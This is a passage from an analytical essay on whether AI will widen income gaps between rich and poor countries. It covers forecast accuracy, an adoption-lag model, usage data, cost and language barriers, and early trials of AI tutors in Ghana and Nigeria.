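Most people have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In March 2025, Todd projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and those numbers were also too low.

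Forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. Forecasters expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, and it scored 40.7%. They expected 60% on simple computer tasks, and it scored 72.6%. Their one large error was on a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 points too low. All three forecasts were too low, so they give no evidence that forecasters systematically expected too much.

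This record is a reason to think that the rapid scenario is more likely than economists (14%) or superforecasters (12.6%) estimated. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated AI the most. The record is a weaker reason to change the growth forecasts within the scenario, because test scores do not measure economic output. The rapid scenario also requires advances in robotics, which a mathematics test cannot measure.

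Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is closer to what the growth forecasts predict. By Todd's count, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. That is still less than 0.1% of annual world output, which is roughly $110 trillion. Customers may get far more value from AI than they pay for, but even several times this revenue would be hard to see in national statistics.

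So far, AI's clearest effect on the American economy comes from building it. Estevao (2026) writes in *AI Can Lift Global Growth* that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and that GDP would have been markedly weaker without AI. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) also says AI investment is giving growth a significant boost. But constructing a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later becomes more productive by using it, and investment contributes to growth only while it keeps rising.

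Productivity is the better test, and it has not yet surged comparably. American total factor productivity grew by about 1% a year on average over the five years to 2025, according to figures used by Karger and colleagues. It grew by about 2% a year in the decades after the Second World War, and the computer boom of the late 1990s added perhaps 0.65 percentage points to the annual rate. This is weak evidence against an AI boom, because a five-year average ending in 2025 would barely reflect a change that began that year.

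Better data would not yet do much to show which forecast is right. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the modest and extreme scenarios both produce small effects today and stay nearly the same until 2027.

### Forecasts for poor countries

The World Bank's economists found few studies of how AI will affect productivity in developing countries. These studies generally forecast much smaller gains there than in rich countries, partly because of the kind of work people do. AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies but only 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm or work with their hands.

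In an International Monetary Fund scenario with high adoption of AI, sub-Saharan Africa's GDP is about 4% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, according to Coefficient Giving. That adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth each year, or roughly $80 a person by the tenth year at today's average income of around $2,000. Income per person would grow by about 1.9% a year instead of 1.5%, which is useful but not enough to catch up with a rich country growing at 2%.

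The World Bank's global scenarios look better for developing countries only because they apply the same productivity gains everywhere, an assumption the bank's economists call especially optimistic for poorer countries. Potential growth, the fastest an economy can grow without pushing up inflation, is about 4.1% a year in emerging and developing economies this decade, down from 5.9% in the 2000s. Adding the bank's three AI boosts to this rate gives 4.7%, 5.1% and 6.0%.

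So developing countries would need to match the best decade of productivity growth on record just to get back to their pace in the 2000s. Kenworthy and Papagianni, two World Bank researchers, say that even the smallest of the three boosts would require these countries to improve their digital infrastructure, skills and regulation.

None of the forecasts above 6% is specifically for poor countries. Growth of 18% a year comes from having machines that do the work and can produce more machines. A country without them would still benefit from cheaper imports and new medicines, but its own growth would depend on when it could get the machines and use them.

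## How a delay in adoption widens the income gap

If AI speeds up growth in the leading economies and poor countries follow the same path some years later, everyone gets richer but the income gap widens. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) turns this argument into a simple model. The accompanying essay for Coefficient Giving, where Latham-Proença makes grants to speed up catch-up growth, uses an analogy from the Tour de France. A cyclist 30 seconds behind the leader on a flat road may still be 30 seconds behind when both are racing downhill, but at that higher speed the distance between them is much greater.

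The adoption lag is the number of years by which a poorer country trails the leading economies in putting a technology to productive use. Suppose a country's lag is ten years, and its income always equals what people in the leading economies earned ten years earlier. If the leading economies grow by 2% a year, they are about 1.2 times as rich as this country. If they grow by 18%, they are about six times as rich, although the lag is still ten years.

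### Deriving the gap

The model starts from the tasks described in the previous section. Over a 15-year takeoff, machines in the leading economies take over all the work that people do now, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks are left. Growth there rises from 2% a year to 18%. Developing countries outside China get the same boost ten years later.

To isolate the effect of the delay, Latham-Proença compares two paths for the same developing country. On one path the boost arrives immediately, and on the other it arrives D years late. If g is the country's ordinary growth rate and b(t) is the boost in year t, then

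growth with no lag = g + b(t)

growth with a lag = g + b(t − D)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes g and leaves b(t) − b(t − D), the rate at which the two incomes move apart. This stays positive until the delayed path has finished its own takeoff, in year 25. After that, both incomes grow at the same rate and the gap stops widening. By then the country without a lag has gained the equivalent of D extra years of the full boost, B, so

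income with no lag ÷ income with a lag = exp(B × D)

The boost, B, is 16 percentage points because it is measured from the leading economies' 2% growth rate before the takeoff. With a ten-year lag, the ratio is exp(0.16 × 10), or 4.95. Latham-Proença gives developing countries a slightly higher ordinary growth rate of 2.5%, but this rate is g, which cancels out. The formula compounds growth continuously, whereas compounding once a year would give a ratio of about 4.3.

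The table applies the model's equations to the average income of low- and middle-income countries outside China.

| Year | Growth in leading economies | Income with no lag | Income with a ten-year lag | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | $4,200 | $4,200 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.4% | $5,000 | $4,800 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 12% | $7,600 | $5,400 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 18% | $16,900 | $6,400 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 18% | $42,700 | $9,700 | 4.4 |
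| 25 | 18% | $108,000 | $21,800 | 5.0 |

People in the lagging countries end up with about a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay. They are still nearly three times as rich as they would be with no AI, since ordinary growth of 2.5% would bring their income to about $7,800.

American income per head, starting from $75,000, would reach about $1.7 million in the same 25 years. The United States would go from 18 times as rich as the average developing country to 78 times as rich. An income that high shows how extreme the central scenario is. The 18% figure comes from Korinek and Suh's model, in which people eventually invest 56% of everything the economy produces. Latham-Proença uses the 18% figure as a published benchmark for full automation, not as a forecast.

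The gap is much smaller with less growth or a shorter lag. This table gives the final ratio of income without a lag to income with one.

| Final growth in leading economies | 5-year lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 7.7% (machines take over half of today's human tasks) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 12.1% (three-quarters) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 18% (all) | 2.2 | 5.0 | 24.5 |

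Growth of 5% a year is close to what AI experts forecast for the 2040s if AI progress is rapid. At that rate, a ten-year lag in adoption would leave developing countries' incomes about a quarter lower than they could have been. That is a serious loss for a poor country, but about 12 years of ordinary growth would make up for it.

### Where the ten years come from

Poor countries could adopt AI late simply because of the work they do. AI is better at office work than at physical work. Banking, law and software make up a much larger share of the American economy than of Mali's, where farming and mining matter more. In *AI and the global productivity divide*, an OECD paper, Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues expect low-income countries to gain less for this reason. A BIS paper on 56 economies, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, likewise found that industries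 relying on knowledge and skilled labour gain the most, even after allowing for the use of robots.

Poor countries also lack many of the complements, the other things a technology needs to be profitable. China already has factories full of car-making robots, so those factories can start using a better robot right away. Zambia would have to build the car factory first. Machines are expensive too, and businesses in poor countries pay higher interest on the loans to buy them.

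Low wages delay adoption even where employers have everything they need to use the technology. In an example from Coefficient Giving, owning and running a robot that does one worker's job costs $50,000 a year. A worker in Seattle costs $65,000 a year, so the employer saves $15,000 by switching to the robot. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so switching would cost the employer an extra $48,000 a year.

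As machines get cheaper, the robot eventually pays for itself in Lilongwe as well. If the cost of machines relative to labour is r times worse in the poor country, and machine costs halve every h years, the lag is

D = h × log₂(r)

Here log₂(r) is the number of times costs must halve to cancel out the disadvantage. A tenfold disadvantage takes 3.3 halvings, so if costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years.

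In the robot example, comparing wages alone gives a 32.5-fold disadvantage and a lag of about 15 years. But Latham-Proença points out that the right comparison is the cost of completing a task. A Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of a Seattle accountant's salary but also process fewer accounts in a year. If each worker in Lilongwe did a third as much as one in Seattle, the robot would replace three workers with combined wages of $6,000 a year, and the lag would fall to about ten years. Expensive credit or unreliable electricity would lengthen the lag again.

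Nobody has measured r for AI, so Latham-Proença mainly relies on history. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies spread through 139 countries over about two centuries. They fitted a curve to each technology's use in each country. A curve that starts later means the technology arrived later, and a curve that stays lower means people use it less even after it arrives.

New technologies now reach countries much sooner after they are invented. Across all 25 technologies, the average country got a technology 42 years after its invention, but it got the internet after only six. Rich countries also wait for inventions to arrive, so Latham-Proença compares early adopters with late ones. The late adopters trailed by about six years for the internet and personal computers and about eight for mobile phones.

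The gap in how much countries use a technology has grown. Average use outside the West is 47% of the Western level, and the countries that use a technology most use it about eight times as intensively as those that use it least. Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-1800s to these differences in use.

Latham-Proença adds a few years to the six-to-eight-year arrival lag to account for lower use, giving a total delay of ten years, and considers 15 or 20 years real possibilities. Ten years seems optimistic to me for robots and factories, judging by consumer goods that are far easier to adopt.

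 Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa, and they need no factory around them.

### What a year's faster adoption is worth

Coefficient Giving estimates that the ten-year lag would cost developing countries about $1.2 quadrillion in income, with future income discounted at 4% a year. That is about 11 years of current world output. Adopting AI one year sooner would be worth about $42.6 trillion.

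The essay also converts these sums into an equivalent number of lives saved, using the welfare units with which Coefficient Giving compares grants. A 1% rise in one person's income for one year counts as 500 units, whether that person earns $2,000 or $20,000, and saving a life counts as 3.3 million. By this method, adoption one year sooner is worth as much as saving 115 million lives, and removing the whole lag is worth as much as saving 1.86 billion. The model does not predict that anyone would die because of the delay.

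The totals depend heavily on very fast growth continuing. More than three-quarters of the welfare loss falls in the last ten of the 25 years, when growth without a lag would be 18.5% a year. The loss would be about half as large if full automation brought growth of 10% instead of 18%, and nearly two-thirds smaller if people kept half of the tasks they do now.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of speeding up adoption. Adoption lags partly because labour is cheap, so a government that paid employers in Lilongwe to buy the $50,000 robot early would waste money. The gains have to come from removing the other causes of delay, such as expensive credit, tariffs on machines and power cuts. Latham-Proença's follow-up essay, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), therefore concentrates on what leads firms to invest in new technology.

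### After the takeoff

Nothing in the model closes the gap after year 25, but Coefficient Giving describes four things that could happen next. If growth stays high everywhere, the fivefold shortfall becomes permanent. If AI's boost to growth fades, it fades first in the leading economies, and poor countries catch up during the last years of their own boost. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap widens without limit, and the leading countries might use their advantage to set the rules for everyone else. Finally, abundance might become so great that income differences stop mattering.

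The fourth possibility is that poor countries start to grow faster than the leading economies. For that, growth would have to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy for free, such as a better way to run a warehouse, rather than from machines, which somebody has to buy and ship.

Growth of 18% a year would surely have to slow eventually, because it would multiply output more than ten-million-fold in a century. The lagging countries would then close the gap that the delay had opened, provided they completed the same growth path. But this could take decades, and many people who were adults when the takeoff began would die before it happened.

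### Reasons the lag might matter less

AI might shorten the delay in its own adoption. For example, a Nigerian firm that lacks the chemical engineers to run a chemical plant might be able to run one with AI's help. Coefficient Giving calls this a reason for hope but doubts that it would outweigh the obstacles.

Under the lag formula, this objection is stronger than the essay allows. If machine costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, a tenfold disadvantage would delay adoption by five years instead of ten, and the final income ratio would be 2.2 instead of 5. Latham-Proença accepts that a very fast takeoff and a very long lag do not fit together well, because the same fall in costs shortens both. Businesses would also have more reason to adopt quickly than they had with tractors or telephones. None of this helps much where the obstacle is a power grid that takes ten years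 to build, or where robot factories sell to high-wage countries first.

The lag may also be less rigid than the model assumes. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes an alternative in which a country closes a fixed share of its distance to the best technology each year. The share, k, depends on how open the country is to trade and investment and how well it can absorb new methods. If the best technology improves at a steady rate g, the ratio of the best technology to the country's own settles at 1 + g/k.

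If k is 10%, the average delay is ten years. The leaders' technology is then 1.2 times as good as the follower's when it improves by 2% a year, and 2.8 times as good when it improves by 18%. The gap widens by a factor of 2.3 instead of 5 because some new methods reach the follower almost at once.

Cheap imports would soften the effect of a delay on living standards, but people still need income to buy them, and a country that imports the products of automation gains less than one that also automates. *AI Meets Trade*, a study of OECD and G20 countries, estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per head over the next decade. Late adopters gain from cheaper imports but still need to adopt AI to stay competitive. The study does not cover the poorest countries, which have less to sell in exchange for imports.

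Rich countries might also regulate AI so heavily that poor ones get ahead. Coefficient Giving thinks competition between the United States, China and Europe makes this unlikely, and expects that if it did happen, the Gulf states would benefit before any poor country.

The argument would be weakened most if robots fell short of expectations. The boom in the leading economies would then end early, and poor countries, which have plenty of young people, could specialise in physical work. Coefficient Giving concedes that its main point would become "much less important" in that case.

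### Countries that never complete the curve

Rasmus Andersen, whose account of export-led growth appears earlier, thinks the model overestimates how well poor countries will do, because it assumes that Mali will eventually automate as fully as the United States and get the same boost to growth. He says that "the dominant historical outcome in many ways was non-catch-up". Many countries have still not fully adopted electricity or computers, generations after rich ones did. AI may also take over the low-wage work that first drove growth in the few countries that did catch up.

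Coefficient Giving largely concedes that war, weak institutions or poor infrastructure could leave a country with less automation for good, but its essay leaves this out to keep the model simple. If machines in a poor country took over only half of the tasks that people do now, growth there would level off at about 8% a year, instead of the 18.5% it would reach with full automation. The shortfall would keep doubling about every seven years. This scenario is closer than a pure delay to what Comin and Mestieri found, which is that technologies arrived almost everywhere but many countries went on using them less.

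*Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an IMF working paper by Imam and Temple (2026), estimates how countries move between levels of productivity. An economy with human capital (people's skills and education) below a certain threshold can expect to spend about 65 years at the lowest level before leaving it, compared with about 25 years for an economy above the threshold. If the chance of leaving were the same every year, it would be about 1.5% a year below the threshold and 4% above it.

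Human capital explains only a modest share of the productivity differences between countries at any one time, so Imam and Temple think it matters mostly because it helps countries absorb new knowledge. Poor countries have narrowed their gaps in machines and schooling more easily than their gap in productivity, so more machines or schooling may not be enough to close the productivity gap. Imam and Temple use the term "Intelligence Divide" for differences in the ability to turn knowledge into productivity, as distinct from differences in access to AI.

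AI could widen or narrow this divide. If it mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms, it will reinforce existing gaps. If it makes new methods easier to learn and adapt where skills are scarce, it could help poor countries catch up. The 65- and 25-year figures predate advanced AI, and countries with better schooling may also have had better governments, so the estimates don't prove that schooling caused the faster progress. They suggest, though, that ten years is a short lag for the countries at the bottom. With a 25-year lag, even 5% growth in the leading economies would leave a country with less than half the income it could have had.

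### Divergence without a lag

Incomes can also diverge when every country gets the new machines at the same time. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* models robots as capital that can replace workers, in a rich and a poor country that differ only in total factor productivity. Higher productivity means higher wages, so replacing workers with robots saves employers more in the rich country. The rich country therefore uses more robots and gains more when they improve. Removing delays at ports and banks would not be enough to stop the gap from widening.

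*Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* (Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren, 2026), a November working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, also addresses the question directly.

The UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reaches a similar conclusion without a growth model. It compares AI to the steam engine and argues that two existing gaps will make its effects unequal. One, the "capability gap", is the difference in countries' readiness to use AI. China holds nearly 70% of the world's AI patents, while about a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline and fewer than one in five of the region's rural residents can do a simple spreadsheet calculation. Average income in Singapore is already nearly 200 times that in Afghanistan.

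The "vulnerability gap" is the difference in who bears AI's harms. The UNDP reports that 4.7% of women's jobs in one sample were highly exposed to automation by AI, compared with 2.4% of men's. It also warns that countries with fragile, fossil-fuelled power systems may host data centres for foreign companies and get the pollution but little of the income. To prevent a new divergence, it wants governments to invest in skills before devices, share computing power and data with neighbouring countries, and plan around the AI systems they can run. It cites One Laptop per Child as a warning, because the programme delivered computers to schools without enough trained teachers, suitable lessons or reliable internet connections.

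The evidence for the capability gap is much stronger than the evidence that poor countries will suffer the most disruption. AI affects a far smaller share of jobs in low-income countries than in rich ones, which limits both the damage and the gains. Differences between men and women are also weak evidence of differences between countries.

According to *What will AI do to global inequality*, the UNDP sees AI "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries", while the World Bank calls it "a lifeline". The two institutions disagree less than these phrases suggest, because the World Bank also says that earlier technological revolutions left much of the developing world behind and that importing AI tools will not be enough. It is more hopeful mainly because it expects cheap tools that work on basic phones to be useful before countries have built everything else.

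## How widely AI is used in poorer countries, and what limits it

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, has reached poorer countries very quickly. About one in six working-age people in the Global South now uses it, compared with nearly three in ten in rich countries. But only productive adoption, which means using AI in ways that change how goods and services are produced, shortens the lag described in the previous section. There is much less evidence of productive adoption than of access to chatbots.

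### The speed of AI's spread

According to the World Bank, lower-income countries adopted the steam engine widely about 80 years after rich countries began using it. The delay was about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, half came from middle-income countries.

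Half of ChatGPT traffic is a small share for middle-income countries, because about three-quarters of the world's people live there and only about a sixth live in high-income countries. If nearly all the other traffic came from high-income countries, people there used ChatGPT more than four times as much per head as people in middle-income countries. Excluding China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, the ratio is still more than three.

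The comparison with steam also mixes two measures. The 80-year figure is how long steam engines took to come into wide use in poorer countries, while the six-month figure is based on where visits to one website came from. ChatGPT also spread quickly largely because people could use it on phones and internet connections they already had, and the internet itself had taken 20 years to arrive. People who are still offline need internet access before they can use ChatGPT.

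By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, according to the World Bank. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so roughly one person in 500 there had adopted it. Use has grown since then. The most optimistic forecasts predict that these countries will see the largest gains from AI.

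### Counting users

The most recent figures for most countries come from Microsoft, whose *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft adjusts anonymous data from its own software for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The second-quarter figures come from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

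| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap has widened in percentage points, as Microsoft reports, but the ratio between the two groups has hardly changed, which means that use is growing at about the same rate in both. A gap in percentage points normally widens in a technology's early years and narrows once the leaders run out of new users, so these figures don't yet show the South falling further behind.

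Usage figures are also a poor guide to economic benefits, because Microsoft counts a student who asks a few questions in the same way as a programmer who works with AI all day. In the first quarter of 2026, 23.1% of working-age South Africans used AI, according to IT-Online, slightly more than the 22.5% in Japan, a far richer country. But South African businesses probably don't get more out of AI than Japanese ones.

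The estimates are least reliable where people use few Windows computers. In Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), some countries have too little data for their own estimate and get a regional average instead. Data are also limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, yet Russia and Iran are both on Microsoft's list of the 15 fastest-growing economies. An International Monetary Fund study of AI activity on Windows devices also finds that poor countries lag behind, but it too misses people who only use phones.

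Other AI companies measure use of their own products. Anthropic compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. OpenAI reported that by May 2025 the number of ChatGPT users was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. These findings are compatible because use can grow quickly from a very low base and still be far below the level in richer countries.

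### What businesses do with AI

The World Bank surveyed about 3,800 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and 392 in the United States. About a fifth of firms with 5 to 19 workers in the six developing countries use AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States. They mostly use AI to find and summarise information, write, and translate. Fewer use it to analyse data, run production or write software.

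The gap between a fifth and a quarter is surprisingly small, but the survey leaves out most of the workforce because it covers only registered firms with at least five workers in manufacturing, construction and services. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in firms with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves, often on farms or in small shops. The survey also doesn't include any low-income countries among its six.

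Even in the surveyed firms, only around 30% of workers use a computer every day. The World Bank finds that developing countries are further behind in complex uses of AI than in simple ones, and that small firms are further behind large ones. Firms with better management and a record of introducing new products are more likely to adopt AI. Firms that haven't adopted AI mainly cite a lack of knowledge and high costs.

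### Internet access and skills

Microsoft's report puts internet use at 65.7% of people in the Global South and 90.1% in the North, and basic digital skills at 48.2% and 70.1%. In the first quarter of 2026, AI use in the South was 15.4%, and the number of AI users was equal to 23% of the number of internet users. If internet use there rose to the North's level and newcomers took up AI at the same rate, AI use would rise to about 21%. That would close nearly half of the gap with the North, which gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from people being offline.

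The same calculation for digital skills gives about 22%. People learn these skills by being online, so the two effects overlap and can't be added together. Both estimates are probably too high, since people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those already connected. Better access would narrow the gap a lot, but a good part of it would remain.

Conditions in the poorest parts of the Global South are much worse than averages for the whole suggest. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, 68% of schools have no consistent internet connection, and nearly a third lack regular electricity, according to the World Bank. Across the region, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. Many adults in low-income countries own a basic mobile phone but no smartphone. They could still use AI through a voice call if the AI understands their language.

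### Language and local data

Early chatbots worked much better in English than in other languages. On a test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 70% in English and 50% in Japanese. Its successor GPT-4o cut the gap to 9 points, and on a harder test GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a gap of no more than two points. Microsoft thinks such improvements are a key reason AI use is growing rapidly in Asia, which has 12 of the 15 economies where it has grown fastest since mid-2025. Use grew by 43% in South Korea, 36% in Thailand and 34% in Japan.

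The timing fits this explanation, but AI companies were also adding other popular features, such as image generation. Japanese is also an easy case because developers have an enormous amount of Japanese text to train their models on. Africans speak as many as 2,000 languages, most of which have very little digital text. None of the 15 fastest-growing economies is in Africa.

Local developers are trying to fill the gap in AI for local languages. In Africa, Lelapa AI trained its model InkubaLM directly in five African languages. The World Bank reports that SEA-LION, a family of models adapted to Southeast Asian languages, sometimes outperforms the largest global models in those languages.

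An AI system can also fail because its training data came from somewhere else. A British model for assessing suspected COVID-19 patients was much less accurate on data from Vietnam, where the patients were different. A tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20% of the pictures nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from the lighting in its training images. Fixing such problems takes local data, which many clinics and ministries still keep on paper.

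### The price of heavy use

Anyone online can ask a chatbot a few questions for free, but heavy use is expensive relative to incomes in poor countries. A chatbot subscription at $20 a month, long the standard price, costs 12% of the average income in sub-Saharan Africa (about $2,000 a year), compared with 0.3% in the United States. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, need far more computing than a chat.

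But the price of any given AI ability is falling fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a particular score on AI tests falls about 13-fold a year, or by half roughly every three months. Average income is about 37 times as high in the United States as in sub-Saharan Africa. If AI had to become 37 times cheaper to be as affordable in sub-Saharan Africa as it is in the United States today, the delay due to price would be only about 17 months under the lag formula in the previous section.

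This is far less than the ten-year lag in Latham-Proença's model, and is a good reason to expect AI software to spread faster than earlier technologies. That reasoning doesn't apply to the phones, data plans and machines people need to use it, because their prices fall much more slowly. The best models may also stay expensive, since developers use cheaper computing to build more demanding systems.

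Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt for free, reduce the cost further. Several developers, many of them Chinese, publish them. A start-up in Nairobi can build a product on DeepSeek or Qwen without spending billions of dollars to train its own model, though it must still pay for chips to run it. This option may become less useful, because the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020, according to the World Bank.

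The World Bank's main hope for the poorest places is "small AI", its term for cheap tools built for one narrow task, such as identifying a crop disease. Some run offline on a phone or laptop. Others use a large model in a data centre but reach people by text message or voice call.

### What preparedness indices measure

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index combines these obstacles into a single score from 0 to 1 for each of 174 countries. It gives equal weight to four areas: digital infrastructure; workers' skills and labour policies; innovation and links to the world economy; and regulation and ethics. The index measures whether countries had what they needed to use AI in 2023, not how much they used it. Rich countries score well in nearly all of these areas, so the effect of preparedness is hard to separate from the effect of being rich.

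Two BIS studies use the index to estimate AI's effects on growth. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (December 2025) found that knowledge-based industries outperformed others by more in better-prepared countries between 2022 and 2023. A follow-up, *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the same improvement in preparedness raises growth by an average of 0.6 percentage points in advanced economies and 0.45 in emerging ones.

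AI probably did not cause much of this. ChatGPT was only a month old at the start of 2023, and few businesses anywhere had reorganised their work around it by the end of that year. Finance and software could have grown faster in well-prepared countries for other reasons, such as the uneven recovery from the pandemic. The researchers also measured each industry's exposure to AI with American data, which assumes a bank clerk in Lagos does much the same work as one in New York.

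The February 2026 study also simulates what would happen if AI raised American productivity by 0.5% a year over the next decade. GDP in advanced economies ends up more than 2 percentage points higher relative to emerging ones. If every country halved its preparedness gap with the United States, the difference would be less than 1 point. The simulation assumes that preparedness matters, so it isn't evidence that preparedness matters. Both BIS studies are a weak guide to the poorest countries, because the BIS counts South Korea and Singapore as emerging economies.

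### From access to productive adoption

Most people in low-income countries still neither have access to AI nor use it. In middle-income countries, AI is widely available and widely used, but mostly in shallow ways, except in software. The World Bank reports that AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is only slightly lower in middle-income countries than in high-income ones. But in the first half of 2025, the share of online job advertisements mentioning AI skills was more than five times as high in high-income countries, which suggests that far fewer employers elsewhere were reorganising work around AI.

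Within countries, too, the gains go to firms already doing well. In China, AI has brought the largest benefits to highly productive firms in regions with good digital infrastructure and competitive markets.

If adoption continues on its present course, the World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. It attributes about two-thirds of this difference to wider adoption in advanced economies and the rest to differences in the kind of work people do. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing countries would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. Much of that lead comes from faster population growth.

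## Trials of AI in schools, clinics, farms and small firms

AI could help poor countries by doing some of the work of the teachers, doctors and farm advisers they lack. The best test of this is a randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random who gets the AI, so that the groups with and without it should otherwise be alike. Only a few such trials have taken place in poor countries. Students in Ghana and Nigeria learned more with an AI tutor. Health workers in Kenya wrote better treatment plans with AI, but their patients did not do measurably better. An AI business adviser helped Kenyan firms that were already doing well and hurt those that were struggling.

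### Tutors in Ghana and Nigeria

Rori is the tutor from Ghana that the World Bank credits with nearly a year of mathematics learning for $5. It runs on WhatsApp and gives short lessons, offering students who get stuck a hint and then a worked answer. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 11 schools run by Rising Academies, the network that created Rori. Five randomly chosen schools gave students a phone to use Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall, while the other six carried on as usual. Between February and August 2023, scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.1 points among students with Rori and by 2.1 points among the others.

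Education researchers usually report such gains in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Rori's effect was 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 64th percentile. The $5 is the yearly cost of adding a student and leaves out the cost of setting up the programme.

The result is less certain than reported because the researchers assigned whole schools to each group but analysed the scores as if they had assigned students individually. Only five schools used Rori, so a chance event at one of them, such as the arrival of a new head teacher, could have substantially affected the result. If a tenth of the variation in students' gains came from differences between schools, the margin of error would more than double and the result would be borderline statistically significant. Students with Rori also got an extra hour of mathematics a week,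 so some of the gain may have come from practice that a worksheet could have provided.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Edo State, Nigeria, of an ordinary chatbot, Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. The researchers invited students aged about 15 from nine public schools with computer labs and selected participants by lottery from the 1,328 who volunteered. For six weeks in mid-2024, those selected could stay after school twice a week for 90 minutes to practise English in pairs with the chatbot, while the other volunteers got nothing extra. A teacher supervised the sessions, and the prompts told the chatbot to act as a tutor instead of handing over answers.

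The winners scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test, which included questions about AI and computers. On English alone, the gain was 0.24. They also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their school's English exam, which covered the whole year's work, so they had learned more than how to pass the researchers' test. The pilot cost $48 a student, though each additional student would have cost about $9.

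Only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test. The researchers still find a gain after correcting for this. Leaving out the largest school cuts the effect from 0.31 to 0.16. For the World Bank, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the code behind *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* and reproduced every result, which makes a calculation error unlikely but does not rule out bias from the missing students.

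The trial also does not show how much of the gain came from the AI. In the World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI*, three of the researchers say they cannot separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of the prompts, the teachers and working in pairs. They think the chatbot played a central part, because after-school tutoring in groups this large usually achieves little. A third group with a teacher but no chatbot would have shown how much the chatbot added.

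De Simone and colleagues also project that a full year of the programme would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. This is hard to believe because, by their own account, the median education trial in low- and middle-income countries raises scores by 0.10 standard deviations.

Across six studies of AI tutoring in five countries, including both of these trials, the World Bank puts the average gain at a more realistic 0.12 standard deviations, or about half a year of ordinary schooling. The Ghanaian and Nigerian trials produced three of the four largest estimates. This may be because AI helps more where students get less teaching, but the World Bank warns that small early trials also tend to overestimate effects. In Türkiye, students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse after losing access to it than students who had never had one. A version designed to stop students taking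 shortcuts largely avoided this problem.

AI can also help teachers with their work. In a Brazilian experiment, software graded essays and gave feedback, so teachers spent more time discussing structure and argument with students. The students' scores on a college entrance exam improved.

### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

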